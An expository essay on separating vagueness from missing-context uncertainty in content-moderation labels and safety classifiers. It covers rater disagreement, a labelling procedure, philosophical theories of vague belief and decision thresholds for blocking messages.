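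If two raters judge the same message in the same context, the chance that they disagree is 2r(1 − r), so the first term, disagreement within contexts, is half the rate at which such pairs disagree. A dataset with one rating per item has no such pairs, so developers can't calculate the split however large the dataset is. With small panels, the observed share times its complement understates the disagreement. Multiplying that product by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of raters, corrects for this and adds a quarter for panels of five.

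Each real message was sent in only one context, so there are no others to compare, but a developer can work with groups of similar messages instead. Suppose 200 messages look evenly balanced from their text. Once raters see the context, they unanimously label 60 abusive and 60 harmless, and split evenly on each of the other 80. The disagreement within contexts is 80/200 × 0.25 = 0.10, and the variation between contexts is the remaining 0.15 of the total 0.25. So 60% of the doubt in this group came from missing facts. This estimate depends on how well the messages are grouped, because some of the variation may reflect differences in wording that a better classifier would have noticed.

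### Carelessness and values

Disagreement within a context can come from rater error as well as vagueness. Suppose every rater presses the wrong button 10% of the time. The shares for message A then become 0.9 for the real threat and 0.1 for the quotation, and the variance splits into 0.09 within contexts and 0.16 between them. More than a third of the variance would look like vagueness, even though the message isn't vague.

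*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement about safety labels. First, raters can misunderstand the task or make mistakes. In many safety datasets, for example, raters see a user's request with a model's reply and give a single label, and some judge the whole exchange even when they are instructed to judge only the reply. Second, the policy can leave room for interpretation, as when it bans "offensive language" without specifying whether quoting it to teach is allowed. Third, raters can hold different values. Majority voting treats all three sources alike, although they need different remedies. Better training can reduce the first kind of disagreement and a clearer policy can reduce the second, but neither settles whose values should count.

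Only the second source is close to vagueness, and even that includes policy gaps that have nothing to do with borderline cases. It is also often hard to distinguish from the third source because, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge, clarifying a policy usually requires a choice about values. With message B, half of the raters might believe that any name-calling at work is abuse, and the other half that colleagues should be able to take a joke. Each group would find the case clear, but the rater share would be 0.5, the same as if every rater had hesitated and picked a button at random.

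Agreement figures alone can establish little, as *Paved with True Intents* (2026) illustrates. Two raters scored prompts on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful, and they agreed most often at the ends of the scale. After the study reduced the ratings to two classes, Cohen's κ was 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The study attributes this moderate agreement to its choice of borderline prompts, which came from the mistakes of a strong guard model. That may be the reason, but guard models also make mistakes on prompts whose purpose is unclear.

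### When raters may choose only one answer

The two-button format causes problems in testing as well as training. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rater who must say whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may hear an affectionate name for a Green Bay Packers football fan, and a Dutch rater may hear a wartime slur. Both answers are reasonable, so a test that accepts only one will mark some good answers as errors. Raters need more context here, but when the label's definition doesn't settle a case, they need a sharper definition.

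In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine how this affects the choice of an AI judge, a language model that rates the output of other models. A guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe" rates text in a similar way. Developers usually validate a judge by comparing its ratings with people's. Both the judge and the people normally have to pick one option, a format called forced choice. With the alternative, called a response set, raters mark every option that could reasonably apply.

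Forcing raters to choose one answer hides whether they would also have accepted another. Suppose 100 raters split evenly between "abusive" and "not abusive" on message B. This could happen if all 100 found both verdicts reasonable and chose at random, or if 50 would accept only "abusive" and 50 only "not abusive". Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the response sets (the answers each rater finds reasonable) only if the instructions specify what to do when more than one answer seems right (for example, choose "maybe").

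They assembled 11 rating tasks covering properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency, with at least three human ratings per item. The judges were commercial language models, eight in the preprint and nine in the published version. In the preprint, each judge rated each item ten times in each format. The researchers then selected the best judge by various measures of agreement with people, and tested how well it decided which outputs to filter and estimated how many outputs had the property.

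The human raters had made only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume what the raters' response sets would have been. They used a number β, the probability that a rater who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. If 40% of raters call a comment toxic and β is 0.3, the share who would accept "toxic" is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.3 = 0.58. A filter that removes any comment that at least half of raters would accept as toxic would remove this one, although 60% of them chose "not toxic".

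In the published results, judges chosen by the usual validation performed as much as 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. The preprint gives 30% and reports a gap of that size on the toxicity task. Under forced choice, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on that task and Mistral Small seventh out of eight. Against the modelled response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

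These figures are from the bad end of the range. On some tasks both methods chose the same judge, and if β is below about 0.2 or 0.3, comparing the full distribution of votes in the right direction does almost as well as using response sets. The harm from forced choice in practice therefore depends on how often people find both answers acceptable, which was assumed in the experiments, not measured. The case for asking people for response sets is still strong, because 100 paired ratings, each with a forced choice and a response set, were enough to recover most of the benefit in the preprint's experiments.

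But response sets alone don't distinguish message A from message B. A careful rater who sees only the text will mark both answers for message A, because it could be a threat or a quotation, and also for message B, because it is a borderline case. Only the rating with context distinguishes the two messages.

### A labelling procedure

The following procedure collects what the variance split needs, along with a few answers that help to explain it.

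1. **Rate the text alone.** Ask for a verdict, then for one sentence on what the rater thinks is going on. Raters for *Paved with True Intents* wrote descriptions of the intent behind prompts, with a median length of 11 words, so this needn't take long. If those who say "abusive" describe a threat and those who say "not abusive" describe a game, they disagree about the facts.
2. **Rate it again with the context.** Show the conversation and whatever is known about the people in it, and keep the policy the same. Raters may stick to their first answer out of habit, so for some items a fresh group should see the context from the start. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) uses a similar comparison with language models as raters, showing them replies to news comments with and without the comment that each one answers.
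3. **Ask whether the opposite verdict would also be reasonable.** The question should be about a person who knows the same context and applies the same policy. This is a response set in a form that raters can answer without training.
4. **Rate severity on its own scale.** Ask how bad the harm would be if the content is what it appears to be. Where the context is still unknown, ask separately about each reading.
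5. **Keep every individual rating.** Store the rater, the verdict, the context shown and the version of the policy. An average can be computed from the ratings at any time, but nobody can get the ratings back from an average.

The question in step 3 is better than an "unsure" button. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), people labelling images of digits could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit. One of the paper's methods counts "unsure" as half a "yes", while a separate score records how often each person was unsure. The separate score is a good idea, but it would not distinguish an "unsure" about message A from an "unsure" about message B.

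The share of raters who choose a label can't replace the severity scale in step 4, even when the label mentions severity. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) uses Civil Comments, a public dataset of 1.8 million comments, in which the value for "severe toxicity" is only the fraction of raters who chose that description.

Once the answers are in, the pattern across raters suggests a cause.

| Verdicts with the context shown | Is the opposite verdict reasonable? | Likely cause of the doubt |
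|---|---|---|
| Raters agree, after splitting on the text alone | Mostly no | Missing facts |
| Raters split | Mostly yes | Vagueness |
| Raters split | Mostly no | Differing values, or different readings of the policy |
| One rater differs from all the others, or changes verdict when asked again | Varies | Carelessness, though a lone dissenter may be right |

The third pattern needs more investigation, but asking raters for their reasons is not very reliable. Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people often can't accurately report how they reached a decision, so they infer each rater's policy from that rater's labels instead. They record which of 483 safety-related concepts, such as ammunition, appear in each text, then fit a simple rule that predicts the rater's verdicts from those concepts. The rules predicted more than 80% of the labels that language models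 gave, and comparing rules shows which concepts one group of raters treats as unsafe and another doesn't. This analysis is only possible if the dataset records which rater gave each label.

A developer can use the ratings to train a classifier with two outputs. The first is trained to predict the rater share, as usual. The second is trained to predict r(1 − r), measured with the context shown and corrected for panel size. Its penalty is the squared error, which is lowest when the output equals the average of its target. From the text alone, a well-trained classifier would give 0.5 and 0 for message A, and 0.5 and 0.25 for message B. The second output would still include disagreement caused by carelessness and differences in values, so a developer should clean up the ratings first.

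### What the procedure costs

An ordinary labelling job with 1,000 items, five raters and one verdict each produces 5,000 answers. The full procedure asks each rater for two verdicts, a sentence, a judgement about the opposite verdict and a severity rating, which makes 25,000 answers. Reading the context will often take longer than answering the questions, because the fifty messages before the one being labelled take minutes to read and an agent's log can take an hour. Guerdan and colleagues also expect raters to need more thought when giving response sets, which would make each rating cost more.

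Collecting these labels has drawbacks besides expense. Raters have to read private conversations, which the developer may have no right to show them, and they see more upsetting material than they would without context. Severity ratings from ordinary raters are also weak evidence when the harm is technical. For example, someone who doesn't know chemistry can't judge how dangerous instructions for making a gas would be.

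Asking fewer people for more detail saves money but has drawbacks. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) describes earlier proposals in which a few raters each give probabilities for the likeliest answers, and notes that people find it hard to give accurate probabilities. A rater who answers "50%" also merges the two quantities. Using volunteers could also save money. Wróbel and colleagues recruited more than 1,500 of them, though for short texts.

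Language models can rate comments very cheaply, but they may not reproduce human judgement, so a developer who wants to know how much people disagree still needs human raters. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, labelled about 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments. Its labels agreed only weakly with the reference labels (κ = 0.25). It flagged 65% of the comments labelled toxic in the reference data and 19% of the others.

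Most developers should therefore run the full procedure on a sample and collect ordinary votes for the rest. For a dataset of 100,000 items, the sample might be 1,000 items that a first classifier scored between 0.3 and 0.7, where the two quantities are most likely to be confused, plus a few hundred chosen at random from the whole dataset. The random items are needed to catch texts that raters unanimously misread, like message A, because those texts would never score in the middle of the scale.

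## Whether one number can express both vagueness and uncertainty

A classifier trained on labels that separate vagueness from uncertainty can report two numbers for each message, but a forum still has to post the message or block it. The easiest way to decide is to merge the two numbers first. The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that a merged number is the right measure of a rational person's belief. Stephen Schiffer, another philosopher, thinks that vagueness and uncertainty produce two kinds of partial belief, which follow different rules. Neither view was designed for classifiers, but they lead to different accounts of what the 0.5 for message A, the possible threat, has in common with the 0.5 for message B, the clown insult.

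### Smith's average

Smith holds the degree theory. For a sentence like "message B is abusive", the degree of truth is the message's degree of membership in the category. His thesis is that a person's degree of belief in a sentence is its expected degree of truth. For each situation that the person can't rule out, multiply its probability by the degree to which the sentence would be true in it, then add up the results. With situations w₁ to wₙ, probabilities P and degrees of truth t, the formula is

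degree of belief = P(w₁)t(w₁) + … + P(wₙ)t(wₙ).

Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, illustrates the view that a degree of belief is an expected degree of truth. Don has one of two heights, both borderline for "tall". "Don is tall" is true to degree d₁ if he has the first height and d₂ if he has the second. On this view, if the heights are equally likely, the degree of belief that Don is tall should be 0.5d₁ + 0.5d₂. If the first has a probability of 0.8, it should be 0.8d₁ + 0.2d₂.

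The same calculation works for a message whose context is in doubt. Suppose the message has a 0.8 probability of being part of a quarrel, where it would be abusive to degree 0.9, and a 0.2 probability of being part of friendly banter, where it would be abusive to degree 0.1. The degree of belief that it is abusive is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

Message A gets 0.5, and so does message B if it is abusive to degree 0.5. Smith's number therefore doesn't distinguish them, and he doesn't intend it to. The formula gives an ordinary probability when nothing is vague and the degree of truth when nothing is uncertain.

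The formula also has the same form as q = Σ P(c)r(c), the score a classifier is trained to give, but with degrees of truth in place of rater shares. A well-trained classifier would therefore output Smith's degree of belief if rater shares matched degrees of truth. They often won't, because an insult that is abusive to degree 0.7 might get a "yes" from every rater.

Smith's main argument for a single number is that a degree of belief is the strength of a person's tendency to act as if something were true, and that tendency can't have two strengths at once. In one of his examples, it is partly vague and partly uncertain whether a dog called Fido is dangerous, but a person who hears Fido bark can't both back away slowly and run off screaming.

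This describes a forum's position well, since a forum can't both post a message and block it. But one action doesn't require one number. Google Cloud's default filter makes a single decision from separate scores for probability and severity. Keefe likewise argues that when a person does one thing in the end, that is no reason to believe a single strength of tendency lay behind it.

### Schiffer's two kinds of partial belief

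Schiffer calls the kind of belief that fits message A standard partial belief. It measures ignorance, and the person who has it usually thinks that somebody better placed could find out more. He calls the kind that fits message B vagueness-related partial belief. In *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, MacFarlane describes a person with such a belief as ambivalent, without thinking that the truth definitely lies on one side.

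Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, illustrates the contrast with a parade of soldiers, each shorter than the last. An observer becomes less confident that each passing soldier is tall. But it would be odd to conclude that the later soldiers are less *likely* to be tall, in the way that they are less likely to be over five foot ten. It would be equally odd for someone who has read the whole row of insults to say that message 60 is less likely to be abusive than message 50.

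Schiffer allows a person to have both a standard and a vagueness-related degree of belief in one sentence. The person also has both degrees of belief in its negation, and the four numbers must add up to 1. The numbers for the messages discussed so far are as follows.

| Message | Standard: abusive | Standard: not abusive | Vagueness-related: abusive | Vagueness-related: not abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
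| A: threat or quotation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B: borderline insult, context known | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Borderline insult or quotation | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Quarrel or banter | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.26 |

Adding the two "abusive" columns gives Smith's number in every row, as long as the vagueness-related beliefs match the degrees of truth. So for a simple sentence, Smith and Schiffer can agree on all the arithmetic except the last addition, which Schiffer would reject because it combines two different things.

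The last row shows a limit of Schiffer's scheme. All of the belief about that message is vagueness-related, although nobody knows whether it came from a quarrel or from banter. A message with a known context and a degree of 0.74 would have the same four numbers. An operator deciding whether to look for more context needs to tell these two messages apart, and so also needs the probabilities of the contexts.

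### Combining two scores

Schiffer's best evidence for two kinds of belief comes from how people combine their beliefs in separate claims. MacFarlane compares two cases involving coins. If someone is about to flip two fair coins, the chance that the first lands heads and the second tails is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Now suppose that the first coin is borderline shiny and the second borderline old, and that someone who has inspected them half believes that the first is shiny and half believes that the second is old. It doesn't seem irrational for that person to half believe that the first is shiny *and* the second is old.

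Wright discusses a similar case from Schiffer, in which Tom Cruise loses his hair one strand at a time while gaining fat. Suppose an onlooker is 0.6 confident that he weighs over 220 pounds and 0.6 confident that he has fewer than 7,000 hairs. If the two are independent, the onlooker should be only 0.36 confident that both are true. But the onlooker doesn't seem to have the same reason to be less confident that he is both fat and bald.

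Schiffer proposes that the vagueness-related degree of belief in "P and Q" is the lower of the degrees of belief in P and in Q, and that the degree for "P or Q" is the higher. Degrees of truth follow the same rules in the usual degree theory.

The probability that two messages are both real threats can't be calculated from their individual probabilities alone. Take two messages like A, each with a 0.5 probability of being a real threat. If they come from unrelated conversations, the probability that both are real is 0.25. If the same person sent both on the same evening, so that either both are real or neither is, the probability is 0.5. If one is real and the other only quotes it, but we don't know which is which, the probability is 0. For two messages like B, the lower-of-the-two rule gives 0.5 however they are related.

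The difference can be large for a classifier with many categories. Suppose a message scores 0.3 in each of ten categories and the policy bans anything that falls into at least one. If the scores are independent probabilities, the chance of a violation is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. If they are degrees of membership, the message is a violation to degree 0.3. An operator who doesn't know which kind of score the classifier gives can't tell whether the message almost certainly violates the policy or only slightly fits each of the ten categories.

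The rules for degrees also have trouble when the claims are related. Suppose one insult in the row is abusive to degree 0.5 and a milder one to degree 0.4. "Both are abusive" sensibly gets 0.4, the lower of the two degrees. But "the harsher one isn't abusive" has degree 0.5, so "the milder one is abusive and the harsher one isn't" also gets 0.4, when it should get 0. MacFarlane makes this objection to Schiffer with an example about two men of different heights, adapted from Keefe.

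Another of Keefe's examples is a patch of colour on the border between red and orange. People agree that it is red or orange, but on Smith's view "red or orange" is only as true as the truer of its two parts. The same problem arises in moderation when a message is on the border between an insult and a threat, and the policy bans both. If it is an insult and a threat to degree 0.5 each, then it is "an insult or a threat" to degree 0.5. A system with a blocking threshold of 0.8 would post it, although a moderator would block it because it breaks one rule or the other.

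Williams (2011), in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a review of Smith's book, finds it implausible that some contradictions deserve a middling degree of belief. If message B is abusive to degree 0.5, Smith has to give "message B is abusive and not abusive" 0.5 as well. The same contradiction gets 0 for message A, which is clearly one or the other in each context, so Smith's theory does distinguish the two messages when the sentences are compound. Smith (2017), in *Undead argument*, answers the general charge that degree theories misdescribe how people use compound sentences, which he thinks others have already rebutted several times. Even if he is right about ordinary usage, a developer shouldn't take the higher of two scores for neighbouring categories, because of how that rule scores the message between an insult and a threat.

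A supervaluationist can avoid these results by defining a sentence's degree as the proportion of acceptable ways of making its words precise on which it is true. The borderline message is either an insult or a threat on all of them, so "an insult or a threat" gets 1. No acceptable way of making "abusive" precise makes the milder insult abusive but not the harsher one, so that combination gets 0. Williams recommends degrees of this kind, and Keefe accepts them as a sometimes useful modelling device.

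But these proportions obey the laws of probability, so anyone who adopts them gives up Schiffer's evidence that the two kinds of belief combine differently. If the ways of making "shiny" precise vary independently of those for "old", the coins are "shiny and old" to degree 0.25, the answer that seemed wrong. How much this counts against the supervaluationist depends on how far we trust our intuition about half-believing that a coin is shiny and old. That intuition is fairly good evidence that confidence needn't shrink as it does with coin flips, but much weaker evidence for an exact rule for combining such beliefs.

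The hunch also arises in cases without vagueness. Wright imagines a word, "schmall", with an incomplete definition. Anyone under five foot six is schmall, anyone over six feet isn't, and nothing settles the cases in between. Beliefs about whether a man of five foot ten is schmall don't get weaker when combined, even though the gap in the definition has sharp boundaries. A content policy has the same kind of gap if it covers private individuals and exempts elected politicians but doesn't mention candidates.

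Combining claims that are both vague and uncertain is harder still. MacFarlane's example is "Frank is bald and Mary is tall", where it is uncertain how much hair Frank has and how tall Mary is, and some of the possibilities are borderline cases. Schiffer's four numbers add up to 1 for each claim alone. But when MacFarlane applies Schiffer's rules to the combined claim, he gets 0.06, 0.44, 0.26 and 0.21, which add up to 0.97. Rounding doesn't explain the missing 0.03, and MacFarlane concludes that Schiffer has only hinted at the rules his theory needs. MacFarlane still finds the idea of two dimensions of belief compelling.

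Smith's method doesn't have this problem, because it combines the claims inside each situation before averaging. Suppose a stricter rule applies to messages that are both abusive and sexual, and that the quarrel-or-banter message is sexual to degree 0.2 in the quarrel and 0.8 in the banter. Its two scores are 0.74 for abusive and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 for sexual. The lower of the two degrees is 0.2 in the quarrel and 0.1 in the banter, so "abusive and sexual" gets 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18. Taking the lower of the two final scores would have given 0.32, and multiplying them 0.24. A developer who needs a score for the combination should therefore train the classifier on the combination directly, or keep the scores for each situation.

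### Whether the same number should lead to the same action

Keefe mainly objects that Smith's formula uses the objective degree of truth where it should use a person's own judgement. For example, Bob and Cam are both looking at Tek, a borderline tall man, and Bob is a little more generous with the word "tall" than Cam. Because both know Tek's exact height, the formula has only one situation to average over, and it gives each of them the actual degree to which Tek is tall. It doesn't account for Bob being more inclined to call him tall.

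A defender of Smith can point out that ordinary probability theory also relies on objective facts about what is true in each situation. Keefe replies that people can still differ under ordinary probability theory, since each person decides how likely the situations are. In Smith's account, people can no longer differ in this way when the facts are known and only the vagueness is left.

The objection is strong against a theory of what people believe, but weaker against a developer's use of the formula, because the developer will take the degrees from human judgements anyway. If strict moderators put message B at 0.6 and lenient ones at 0.4, the developer has to choose whose judgement to use, and the score will reflect that choice. The score is then an average of opinions about how abusive the message would be in each context, which can be useful even though no theory of truth guarantees it.

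Keefe also doubts that degrees of belief and actions are connected as neatly as Smith supposes. In an example she adapts from Dorothy Edgington, someone wants coffee but has no desire for a drink halfway between coffee and tea, and that desire may not increase as the drink gets closer to coffee. The same person could sensibly take a cup that has an even chance of being coffee or tea, even though their degree of belief that the drink is coffee might be 0.5 in both cases.

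Other examples of Smith's support his view better. A basketball coach who wants someone tall will prefer the taller of two borderline candidates. But as Keefe points out, the coach's beliefs about who is taller explain this choice, so "tall" isn't needed to explain it. Similarly, a forum that gives longer suspensions for harsher messages needs a measure of harshness, and the degree to which each message is "abusive" adds nothing to that measure.

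Some philosophers would extend this to every decision. *Vagueness and Decision* describes a "linguistic" picture of vagueness, in which a person's attitudes to precise propositions completely determine what it is rational to do. On this view, a moderator would decide what to do about message B based on its exact words, the colleagues' history and the likely effects. Whether the message is "abusive" would matter only because a policy or an audience uses that word.

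The two messages differ most clearly when it comes to betting. Someone who gives message A 0.5 could accept a bet at even odds that it is a real threat, because the facts would settle the bet. Smith himself thinks it irrational to bet on a borderline case like message B, because nothing would ever settle such a bet. He also describes a bet that pays out in proportion to how true the sentence is, but Keefe considers it unworkable because nobody could agree on the payout. So someone who knows only that the value is 0.5 can't tell whether to bet at even odds. Keefe concludes that the summed value is of little use to someone who doesn't know what went into it.

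Zinke argues for a similar conclusion in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* (2025). According to the paper, two rational people can have identical preferences and the same overall degree of belief and still decide differently, so we shouldn't merge the different kinds of degree.

Such cases arise in moderation. Two moderators might hate to post clear abuse but not much mind posting a middling insult. The first has a message that is equally likely to be vile abuse or a harmless quotation, and the second has message B. Both give their message 0.5, but the first has good reason to block and the second has good reason to post. A defender of Smith could answer that these preferences are about *how* abusive a message is, so the beliefs that count are about degrees and not about the sentence "this message is abusive". That may well rescue his theory of belief, but a system built to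 serve those preferences would still need more than the 0.5. A merged score is enough only if the harm of posting a message rises in proportion to its degree of membership.

Keefe would go further and give up on any uniform account of belief about borderline cases. People may say that they don't know, that the message neither is nor isn't abusive, or that it is "sort of" abusive, and she doubts that each answer reflects an exact degree of belief. A developer can still stipulate what a score measures. But if Keefe is right, a rater who moves a slider to 60% for message B may be giving a number only because the form requires one, and small differences between such ratings mean very little.

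### If the edge is sharp but hidden

Epistemicists hold that vagueness is itself a kind of uncertainty, because a word like "abusive" has a sharp boundary whose location we do not know. On their view, a score of 0.5 for message B is the probability that this boundary falls on the milder side of B, which would make B abusive. Message B is then also a case of uncertainty, but learning more about the message, its sender or its setting cannot remove that uncertainty.

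In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Hartry Field calls one short argument for this view Williamson's puzzle, after the epistemicist Timothy Williamson. Applied to message B, the argument starts from the premise that the message either is abusive or isn't. If it is, then it is a fact that it is, and if it isn't, then it is a fact that it isn't. So there is a fact of the matter about whether message B is abusive. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject one of the premises, and both seem plausible.

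Epistemicism also handles the combinations that cause trouble for degree theories. Suppose the probability that the harsher insult is abusive is 0.5, and the probability that the milder one is abusive is 0.4. For an epistemicist, these are probabilities about where the boundary of "abusive" lies, so "both are abusive" gets 0.4, and "the milder one is abusive and the harsher one isn't" gets 0. Horwich (2000), in *Stephen Schiffer’s theory of vagueness*, calls Schiffer's suspension of classical logic, and with it of the ordinary rules of probability, ad hoc and unnecessary.

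Wright notes, however, that Schiffer's description of people's attitudes, if correct, counts against epistemicism. On the epistemicist view, partial belief that someone is bald should be the same kind of thing as partial belief that he has fewer than 7,000 hairs, and it doesn't seem to be. MacFarlane adds that an epistemicist should have very little confidence that every claim in a long list of independent borderline claims is true. With ten claims at 0.5 each, the probability that all are true is about 0.001, yet it seems reasonable to be about as confident that Harry is bald and thin and nice as that he is bald. An epistemicist can answer that people are poor judges of long conjunctions even when the claims aren't vague.

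The hidden edge itself is harder to accept. In his reply to Horwich, Schiffer finds it incredible that the way people use "bald" could make it mean having fewer than 3,832 hairs. Watson (2026) defends a revised epistemicism that replaces the single sharp line with a stochastic, non-monotonic pattern along a gradient. He thinks we should expect such a pattern if meaning depends on use. If "abusive" followed one, a message could be abusive even though a slightly harsher one isn't, and no single harshness threshold could correctly separate abusive messages from the rest.

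Some people use probabilities for vague words without believing in a hidden edge. Lassiter (2009) treats vagueness as uncertainty about how to interpret a word. Message B's 0.5 could then be the probability that a listener uses a standard of "abusive" that the message meets. This probability is close to what a rater share measures, and a developer can investigate it by asking listeners.

### Believing that nothing settles the question

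Field finds the epistemicist's position "beyond belief". In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, he considers Joe, a borderline case of "rich" whose income, assets and debts are all known. Field thinks it incredible that the question of whether Joe is rich is anything like the question of what is happening inside a particular black hole, which has an answer that nobody can get. He objects that epistemicism blurs the line between facts that can't be checked and cases where there is no fact.

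This difference also exists in moderation. Even if the sender of message A can't be found, there is a fact about what the sender meant, and the recipient's fear was a reasonable response to the possibility of a real threat. On Field's view, there is no such fact about whether message B is abusive. An epistemicist would have to say that both cases involve an unknown fact, one about what the sender meant and the other about what a word means.

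Anyone who says there is no fact of the matter needs to explain what that means. According to Dietz, in *Vagueness and the Conceptual Role of Definite Truth*, Field sees no reasonable prospect of stating the conditions under which "it is indefinite whether P" is true, and dismisses earlier attempts as circular or implausible. Field instead tries to explain what it is to *believe* that a sentence is indefinite. Dietz doubts that this account can meet all the objections to it.

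An account of this kind can drop the requirement that belief in a sentence and belief in its negation add up to 1. Someone sure that message B is borderline would then give 0 to "abusive" and 0 to "not abusive", and the missing 1 represents the belief that neither is definitely so. For message A, the same person would give 0.5 to each. Smith, Schiffer and the epistemicist all give message B a 0.5 for "abusive", but this account gives it a 0, so a system that blocks everything above 0.8 and posts everything below would treat it as clearly harmless. Anyone using such numbers needs to record both, and needs a rule for acting when the verdict is indeterminate, such as the random choice that *Decision making under indeterminacy* considers.

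### What holds on every view

Gathering more context makes sense only when the doubt is like message A's, whatever vagueness turns out to be. Smith, Schiffer, Field and the epistemicist all agree on this, but for different reasons. Smith and Schiffer's reason is that message B's context is already known. Field's is that there is nothing left to find out, and the epistemicist's is that no investigation could discover the only missing fact.

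Errors also accumulate differently for messages like A and B. If a system posts a thousand messages like A from unrelated senders, usually between 470 and 530 of them will be real threats. If it posts a thousand copies of message B, all sent in the same circumstances, an epistemicist would say that either all of them are abusive or none are. On a degree theory, each is half abusive. For a supervaluationist, each way of making "abusive" precise counts either all of them as abusive or none. If a policy team later rules that calling a colleague a clown is abuse, the system will have made a thousand mistakes. An operator can plan for a steady error rate with messages like A. Deciding whether to post messages like B is more like setting a rule, and someone should do it deliberately.

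Developers should also keep the probabilities of the contexts and the degrees within them that are used to calculate a merged score, because the score alone doesn't reveal them. A score of 0.74 could have come from a quarrel that might be banter, a known insult well towards the abusive end of the row, or a threat that is probably real. This is true even for Smith, whose formula starts from these parts. The dispute is over what to call their sum and whether a rational person needs to have one.

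In documentation for users, a developer can explain message B's 0.5 by stating how likely each context is and how people judge the message in each one. Both can be checked without settling what vagueness is. The documentation shouldn't describe the score as a 50% chance that the message is abusive, which assumes that abuse has a sharp but unknown boundary, or describe the message as half abusive, which assumes that truth comes in degrees.

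## Setting a threshold where harmfulness has no sharp edge

Even if good documentation explains message B's score of 0.5, someone still has to choose the threshold for acting on it. Decision theory has a standard rule for making that choice under uncertainty, which requires only knowing how bad each of the two kinds of error would be.

### The rule for uncertainty

Let p be the probability that a message is harmful, F the cost of blocking a harmless message, and M the cost of a miss, meaning a harmful message that the system lets through. If correct decisions cost nothing, allowing the message costs pM on average and blocking it costs (1 − p)F. Blocking is cheaper when pM > (1 − p)F, which is the same as

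p > F / (F + M).

If a wrong block counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 9, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. Message A, the possible threat, has a 0.5 probability of being harmful. The expected loss is 4.5 from allowing it and 0.5 from blocking it, so the system should block it.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of F, the harm from a wrong block, to M, the harm from a miss, so operators can also work out the ratio implied by a threshold they already use. A forum that blocks at 0.8 is treating a wrong block as four times as bad as a miss. That may be reasonable for rude jokes, but few people would accept it for death threats. If correct decisions also do harm, F and M should be differences. For example, if blocking a real threat provokes the sender, M is the harm from allowing the threat minus the harm from blocking it.

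*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* applies this rule to rater shares as if they were probabilities. But it warns that a share near 0.5 can reflect a conflict of values, and it calls the right threshold "a contested value judgment".

### Why the rule can misfire for message B

We know the outcome of message B, the clown insult, so there is nothing to average over. The recipient winced and then laughed. Suppose allowing the message has a loss of 0.3, for a moment's hurt, and blocking it has a loss of 0.7, because two colleagues find that software is blocking their jokes. The system should allow it. But message B has the same score as message A, so a threshold of 0.1 blocks it.

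The rule overestimates the loss from allowing message B. It sets that loss at 4.5, halfway between the loss from allowing clear abuse and the loss from allowing a harmless message, when the actual loss is 0.3. The 4.5 figure is a correct average for message A, since half of such messages will produce a loss of 9 and half will produce none.

| Degree of membership | Cost of allowing | Cost of blocking |
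|---|---|---|
| 0 (clearly harmless) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 (message B) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1 (clear abuse) | 9 | 0 |

Moving the threshold doesn't help, because no threshold blocks message A while allowing message B. A threshold high enough to allow B also lets through messages like A, which are real threats half the time.

The rule also gets mixed cases wrong. It blocks the insult that had an even chance of being a quotation from a game, because the merged score is 0.25. Based on the losses in the table, the expected loss is 0.15 for allowing the insult and 0.85 for blocking it.

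### When a merged score is enough

A message's degree of membership is d, and D(d) is the loss from allowing a message of that degree minus the loss from blocking it. The system should block when the average of D over the possible contexts is above 0. If D is a straight line, a + bd, its average is a plus b times the average of d. The average of d is Smith's merged score, so the operator needs only that score to decide whether to block. With the losses at the two ends of the table, the line is −1 + 10d, which crosses 0 at d = 0.1, the same threshold as before.

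If allowing is better at degree 0 and blocking is better at degree 1, the merged score is enough to decide between them only if D is a straight-line function of degree. Let t be the merged score at which an operator is indifferent about a message that is either clearly harmless or clear abuse. If the merged score is enough, the operator must be indifferent about every message with score t. This includes a message that might have either of two degrees, one below t and one above, with probabilities that make the average t. The operator is indifferent about that message only if the values of D at the two degrees lie on a straight line that crosses 0 at t. Since this is true of every such pair, all the values of D lie on one line.

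The losses from allowing and from blocking can each be nonlinear in the degree, as long as the difference between them, D, is linear. D must also depend only on the degree, which it won't if two equally clear cases of abuse differ in severity. In the table, D is −1, −0.4 and 9, whereas a linear D would have a middle value of 4. With losses like these, Zinke is right that the two quantities shouldn't be merged.

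It is plausible that harm rises in a straight line with the share of readers who find a comment toxic when harm adds up over an audience. If a thousand strangers read a comment, and each one who finds it toxic suffers the same small harm, doubling the share of such readers doubles the total harm. The straight-line assumption is therefore fairly reasonable for the public comments in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*. It is much less reasonable for a private message, because one recipient's hurt isn't an average of what strangers would have felt.

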